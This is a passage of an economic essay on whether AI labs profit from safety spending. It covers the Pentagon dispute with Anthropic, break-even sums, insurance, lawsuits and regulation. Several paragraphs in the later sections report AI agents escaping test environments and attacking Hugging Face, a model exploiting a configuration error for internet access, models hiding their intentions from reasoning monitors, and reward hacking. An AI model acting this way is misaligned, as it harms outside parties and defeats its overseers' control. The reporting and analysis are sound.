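Some safeguards, however, protect both business customers and the public. Anthropic uses separate AI models to catch users who try to trick Claude into breaking its rules. A bank might value this because it stops the bank's customers from extracting company secrets or making its chatbot write hate speech. The same technique makes it harder to get instructions for a weapon, so the bank helps to pay for public safety without intending to, but safeguards that don't benefit the bank lack this support.

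A fairer test of Amodei's claim would compare banks and hospitals, which have a lot to lose from a mistake, with other companies that do as much programming. If Anthropic had a much larger share among the banks and hospitals, safety would be a better explanation. Ramp's new figures on spending by department could also help. Customer service teams accounted for 13.3 per cent of classified spending in October, up from 0.8 per cent in June. These teams have a reason to value safety, because a rude or dishonest chatbot can embarrass a company. But Kharazian expects them to prefer cheap, fast models, which would make them less likely to pay extra for safety.

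### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the company lost its Pentagon contract, and President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. OpenAI made its own deal with the department.

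Consumers reacted within a day. On Saturday, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent from Friday to Saturday. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times the average for the previous 30 days.

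The 295 per cent increase in removals could still represent a small share of users, depending on how many remove the app on an ordinary day. If one user in 1,000 normally does so, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday.

Claude's gain lasted longer than a weekend. *The Inference Bottleneck*, an economic study of AI markets, gives the number of visits to its website each month:

| Month in 2026 | Visits to Claude's website | Change from previous month |
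|---|---|---|
| January | 203 million | |
| February | 288 million | +42% |
| March | 722 million | +151% |

The dispute came to a head at the very end of February, so most of that month's growth must have had other causes. Growth was much faster in March, and the dispute is an obvious reason, though some of the increase might have happened anyway.

ChatGPT recovered quickly, or perhaps was never much affected. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the app had a billion monthly users by June. ChatGPT's share of the assistant market was still falling in May, but Gemini's growth could explain that. The boycott's effect is therefore visible in ChatGPT's figures for days and in Claude's for about a month. After that, nobody can separate it from ordinary competition.

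People could also download Claude for free to show their approval while still using ChatGPT. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey of 237 AI assistant users, found that only 17.6 per cent had used just one assistant in the previous six months.

The effect on businesses is harder to see. Anthropic was already gaining share before the dispute, including 2.8 points in January alone. Its growth then sped up to about 5 points a month until April. But OpenAI's share barely moved between January and March, and most of its loss came in April. If companies were leaving over the Pentagon deal, they waited more than a month, perhaps because of contracts or budgets. By August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) was reporting OpenAI's recovery, and in September OpenAI gained customers faster than Anthropic.

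The rush to Claude suggests that some consumers will reward a company for taking a stand when they hear about it and don't have to give anything up. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of how labs pursue advanced AI, goes further and treats the rush as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may fit together better than critics had assumed. That reads too much into it, because the dispute gave Anthropic enormous free publicity, and some people may have downloaded Claude out of curiosity or dislike of Trump. The refusal also didn't make Claude any safer for the person using it.

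The Defense Department responded by designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can also deter government contractors. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports a warning in the prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

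Any such losses were too small to stop Anthropic's growth. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, just after the break with the Pentagon. We can't tell whether it would have grown faster without the dispute.

### Growing after a scandal

An AI company with a bad safety record can still gain customers. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, made by xAI, posted praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI is now SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. In October 2026, 6.3 per cent of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, and it was the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. Kharazian attributes this growth to its success with programming, a popular agent and plenty of computing power.

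The scandal may still have slowed SpaceXAI's growth. The company has about a seventh as many business customers as Anthropic on this index, and some companies may have refused to consider it. But 15 months after the scandal, a good programming product was bringing in customers quickly. As with Anthropic, businesses seem to have cared most about what the product could do for them.

### Two views of whether the market rewards safety

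Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, argue that the market doesn't yet reward trustworthy AI. They compare the AI market to Akerlof's market for lemons, because a company that pays for safety teams and testing can't prove it is more careful than its rivals, and so can't charge more.

Publishing a model's weaknesses can put a lab at a disadvantage to more secretive rivals, because regulators, competitors and people who want to sue the lab can use the information. Buyers may not give the lab much credit for its openness either, because nobody has verified what it published.

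Investors also have trouble telling the difference. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Seventy-three per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. But only 27 per cent felt they had the expertise in-house, and 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

The same paper rates how well ten existing schemes and tools send a signal to the market. Six of them, including ISO 42001, score "None". Only the Digital Trust Label, the Swiss label that Scharowski and colleagues tested, scores "Strong". The ratings are based on documents about the schemes, not on sales. Some of the ten, such as the OECD's AI principles, aren't certificates, so they wouldn't be expected to send the signal that a certificate does.

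The rating for ISO 42001 may also be too harsh, or at least temporary. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves describe how SOC 2 became practically compulsory for many software suppliers once large customers started asking for it. The same could happen with ISO 42001 if enough banks and governments required it in their contracts. The paper also argues for a new certificate based on real-world results, and that argument depends on the existing certificates being inadequate.

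Amodei and the Digital Trust Council may both be right about different things. Customers can reward a company for making a model that follows instructions, but not for removing a danger they never heard about. A famous lab can partly make up for this with its reputation, but a start-up selling an AI agent to hospitals can't, so the start-up would probably gain more from a credible certificate.

Anthropic's legal structure also allows for the possibility that the safest choice may not always be the most profitable. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

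Anthropic doesn't seem to be relying on customers to reward its most demanding safety measures. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will limit the pace of frontier development only if the rest of the industry does the same. If it expected customers to reward it for slowing down, it would have less reason to wait for the others.

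## What safety spending would have to earn an AI lab

A lab with $10 billion in annual sales that spends $300 million a year on safety would need about 5 per cent more sales to earn the money back. That looks achievable for safety work that customers notice, such as making a model more reliable. It is much harder for work that protects the public, because most people who benefit pay the lab nothing. On present evidence, insurance and lawsuits could make up only a little of the difference.

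### The break-even calculation

The inputs here are illustrative and don't come from any real lab's accounts. Suppose the lab has a margin of 60 per cent, meaning that it keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying for the computing power and support that the customer uses. To recover $300 million from extra sales, it needs

$300 million ÷ 0.60 = $500 million

which is 5 per cent of its revenue. At a margin of 40 per cent it would need $750 million.

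Charging more is an easier way to recover the money if customers accept it, because it adds nothing to the lab's computing costs. A 3 per cent premium brings in $300 million if no customers leave. If the lab charges 5 per cent more, it can lose about 3 per cent of its customers and still break even.

Some safeguards annoy customers and so reduce sales. If one reduces sales by 1 per cent, the lab loses $100 million of revenue and $60 million of profit. It then has to win $600 million of new sales to cover the full $360 million.

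Safety spending can also prevent losses. Its yearly value to the lab is the reduction in the yearly chance of an incident multiplied by the incident's cost. If a serious incident would cost the lab $5 billion in lost customers, legal bills and delays, and the spending cuts its chance from 3 per cent a year to 1 per cent, the lab avoids an average of $100 million a year in losses.

The full sum is:

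change in profit = margin × (sales won − sales lost) + income from higher prices + losses avoided − safety spending

The table leaves prices unchanged and gives every amount in millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | Profit on sales won | Profit on sales lost | Losses avoided | Spending | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers don't respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | −300 | −300 |
| Sales rise by 5% | +300 | 0 | 0 | −300 | 0 |
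| The lab wins 6% more sales from rivals, but a safeguard drives away 1% | +360 | −60 | 0 | −300 | 0 |
| The same, and incidents become less likely | +360 | −60 | +100 | −300 | +100 |
| Every rival then does the same | 0 | 0 | +100 | −300 | −200 |

In the last row, rivals win back the customers they lost. The customers who left because of the safeguard may also return, since every lab now has it. The lab is still $200 million a year worse off than if no lab had spent the money. Its loss could be slightly smaller if an accident at one lab frightens customers away from all of them, as happened to American chemical companies, because its rivals' safety work would then protect it too.

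The chance of an incident is the least reliable input. If the spending cut it from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the avoided losses would be worth $25 million instead of $100 million. Nobody has a long record of serious AI incidents to estimate these chances from, so an executive could justify a large safety budget or a tiny one by choosing a different estimate.

### Who benefits from the work

A single figure for "safety spending" hides large differences in who gets the benefit.

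| Kind of safety work | Who benefits most | How much of its value the lab can charge for |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and security | Customers | Most of it, if customers can see the difference |
| Safeguards against misuse | People whom a misuser would have harmed | A small part, plus the profit on any model the lab would otherwise hold back |
| Protection from lawsuits and regulators | The lab | Little directly, but the lab keeps what it saves |
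| Reducing catastrophic risk | The public | Almost none |

Customers have an obvious reason to pay more for a programming agent that no longer deletes their files. That premium will probably shrink as rivals improve their own agents, as with any product feature.

Misuse safeguards can earn a lab more than customers would pay for them directly. If a lab won't release a powerful model until it has protection against hackers, the protection is worth the profit from releasing the model sooner. Suppose the model would add $200 million a month to sales, at a 60% profit margin. A safeguard that brings its release forward by two months is then worth $240 million in profit, even if no customer likes the safeguard. This depends on the lab obeying its own rule, because a lab that would have released the model anyway gains no extra months of sales.

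Legal protection mostly saves a lab money, though the lab can sell some of that protection by promising to cover its business customers' legal costs. How much it saves depends on what courts and regulators do.

Customers get almost no private benefit from paying to reduce catastrophic risk. If a billion people each valued the reduction at $1 a year, it would be worth $1 billion a year in total. But each of them could use a rival's cheaper model and get the same protection, so the lab would struggle to collect even a small part of that money.

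One safety measure can have several kinds of benefit. Monitoring an AI agent might stop it from damaging a customer's files, attacking a stranger's website or getting the lab sued. The lab can charge the customer only for protecting the customer's files.

### What delay costs

Delaying or restricting a model can cost a lab more than its safety staff do. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called this an unusual stance for a company reportedly preparing to sell shares, but said it could pay off in the long run.

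By June, Anthropic was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), a blog post on the company's announcements. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

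Most customers therefore waited about two months. On the assumptions above, that delay would cost the illustrative lab $240 million in profit, nearly as much as its annual safety budget. Anthropic's loss is harder to estimate because its revenue more than doubled that quarter, and the restriction brought publicity and contact with large organisations that might become customers.

A lab loses more by delaying a release when rivals are close behind. Anthropic expected that many other companies might have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. A lab with a six-month lead that waits two months gives up a third of its time as the only seller of such a model. The delay also protects the public less if a careless rival soon releases a similar model.

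In a July 2026 accident, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would slow development of its next model, Astra, until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

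OpenAI did estimate one running cost, that of monitoring, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the illustrative lab spent $500 million a year running such models, monitoring would add $100 million. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites earlier OpenAI research which found that monitoring a model's written reasoning doesn't prevent all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intentions.

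OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitors had detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. A Chinese news report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), adds that the alarm went off within 15 minutes and that OpenAI would start a new training run instead of resuming the old one. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service kept working.

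This pause therefore cost OpenAI few sales at the time, but the company lost research time and whatever it had spent on the abandoned run. If the illustrative lab's research computers cost $3 billion a year, leaving them idle for 11 days would waste about $90 million, though the lab could probably use many of them for other work. Releasing a new model 11 days late would cost it another $44 million in profit. A lab with $10 billion in sales could easily survive these losses. A delay of several months would be much more serious if rivals kept going.

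The same Chinese report says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, disclosed three escapes from test environments and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, which is a guess, the move costs about $150 million a year. Anthropic also loses the features those engineers would have built.

### Why safety might pay anyway

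Some safety research improves the product enough that a lab would want it even without the safety benefit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as a way to make AI do what people want. In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The technique became a basic part of making chatbots.

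OpenAI's current work on reward hacking could pay in a similar way. Reward hacking is when a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended. A business that buys a programming agent doesn't want code that passes the tests but doesn't work, so it benefits when the lab fixes the problem. If the lab spends $100 million of the illustrative budget on research like this, and the research pays for itself through better products, the lab needs to recover only the other $200 million.

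Trust might also bring in banks, hospitals and other customers in regulated industries. Ten new customers worth $50 million a year each would be enough to break even. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite surveys by Bain and IBM suggesting that firms that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. That would help a lab that makes such investment easier for its customers. But Bain and IBM both sell advice about adopting AI, and firms with good controls may adopt it faster just because they are better run.

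A lab also has a reason to spend on safety if its researchers care about it and might otherwise leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused in August. If a pause kept 20 researchers who would each cost $5 million to replace, it would save the lab $100 million, more than the idle computers cost in the example above. But Freedman's claim is a judgement about what people who stayed would otherwise have done, which is hard to check.

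Investors may value an AI lab's reputation for safety but dislike paying for it. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company would be able to elect most of its directors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's duty to balance profit against the public benefit could lead some investors to value the shares less. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand, but advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its best models.

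### Racing, and losses too big for one company

A lab willing to spend money on safety may still be unwilling to fall behind its rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to stay more protective than the rival (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A company that believes this will see a long pause as very damaging to its business.

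Safety teams are also easy to cut. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division. These examples show that a customer can't rely on a team's existence as a lasting commitment, though they don't prove that the companies became less safe, since the staff may have done similar work elsewhere.

A lab that pays for a certificate to win customers benefits most if its rivals don't get one, whereas a lab that delays a model does best if its rivals delay too, because customers then have no better model to switch to. This may be one reason the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), though they may also be sincerely worried.

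The largest risks create a further problem, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, a lab is worth $200 billion, and a safety measure costing $300 million a year would cut the annual chance of the catastrophe from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The measure would be worth $1 billion a year to society but at most $200 million a year to the lab's owners, who can lose only their $200 billion. They would be at least $100 million a year better off without it.

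Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes. Even a very rich lab could be judgment-proof. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which would cover almost any ordinary lawsuit but only about an eighth of the damage in this example.

An AI catastrophe would also harm the people who run the labs, so they have reasons to prevent it that aren't financial. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Someone who believes that can justify safety research without expecting it to increase sales. But he may also believe that a less careful company would take the lead if his own fell behind, in which case the same fear is a reason to go faster.

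### Whether insurance would change the sum

An insurer can reward a lab only for preventing losses that the policy covers. Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million, and the lab's safety work cuts the chance of a full claim from 3 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The insurer's expected payments fall by $10 million a year, so it could take that much off the premium. The discount would cover about 3 per cent of the lab's safety budget.

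Larger policies would give a larger discount, but insurers may not offer such policies. Anthropic has warned that the entire industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, which suggests that insurance will give labs the least incentive to prevent the risks that customers also pay least to reduce.

A government could cover losses above what private insurers will accept, as some do for nuclear accidents. That would help victims, but it would improve a lab's incentives only if the government charged riskier labs more. Officials would find the right charge about as hard to calculate as insurers would.

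### What a lawsuit adds

Liability can make a lab pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* turns the externality argument into a legal claim that people who use the internet shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

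California is asking for $2,500 per proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which would bring the penalty to about $200,000 if each time counted as one violation. If the court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the penalty would be about $44 million.

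$44 million is only 15 per cent of the illustrative lab's yearly safety budget. The state's other demands could matter much more. It wants the court to order an end to the alleged nuisance, and OpenAI could also have to give up money it gained. A court order that stopped a lab's testing for three months would probably cost it more than the fines. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a challenge that every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

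Penalties also deter labs only if someone discovers the harm. California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If a lab expects half of its incidents to stay hidden, it will count only half of the possible penalty when deciding how much to spend on safety.

A lab that monitors its agents carefully will find more incidents, and a court may then use them against it. Liability could therefore discourage monitoring unless the law requires it or treats it as evidence of reasonable care. An outside safety assessment could help by giving the court something other than the lab's own records to judge it by.

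### Rules for buyers and rules for everyone

A government or a group of large companies could quickly change this calculation by refusing to buy from labs that don't meet a safety standard. If the rule put $500 million of the illustrative lab's annual sales at risk, keeping those sales would pay for the whole $300 million budget. But the standard would have to cover the safety work the buyer wants. A rule that required only ISO 42001 might improve paperwork without adding any protection from catastrophe.

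The clearest evidence from 2026, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, suggests that safeguards can lose a lab business. A government can use its purchasing power to weaken safeguards as well as to demand them.

Mandatory standards deal with rivals more directly. If the law made every lab of this size spend $300 million, none would lose customers to a rival that skipped the work, and all could raise prices by about 3 per cent to cover it. Smaller labs would find this harder, since $300 million is 30 per cent of sales for a lab that sells $1 billion a year. A sensible law would require less of companies whose models can do less damage.

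California and the European Union already regulate the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both the Californian and European laws, and cites ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach. A voluntary standard can therefore help a lab meet a legal duty, even if no customer asks about it.

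The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue for companies that provide general-purpose models. For the illustrative lab, this would be $300 million, the same as its safety budget. If the lab thought it had a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine each year, its expected fine would be $30 million a year. Regulators would need to catch most violations, or add other penalties, for penalties alone to justify the spending.

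Some labs want more rules. OpenAI has backed four bills in California, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. It has also promised to argue for international agreement on when AI development should slow or stop. Rules like these could help OpenAI commercially as well as serve the public, because a lab that already pays for monitoring and outside assessors would gain if its rivals had to pay too.

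That kind of agreement needs governments that want it. In September, President Trump agreed with China's President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but Condon reports that he then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Without common rules, a lab that slows down in one country still has to worry about competitors in another.

Legal minimums have the same weakness as pass-or-fail certificates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that a minimum can become a ceiling, because companies aim to comply and get no reward for doing more. If the law required the illustrative lab to spend $300 million on protecting the public, the lab would have a good reason to spend that much but hardly any commercial reason to spend more.
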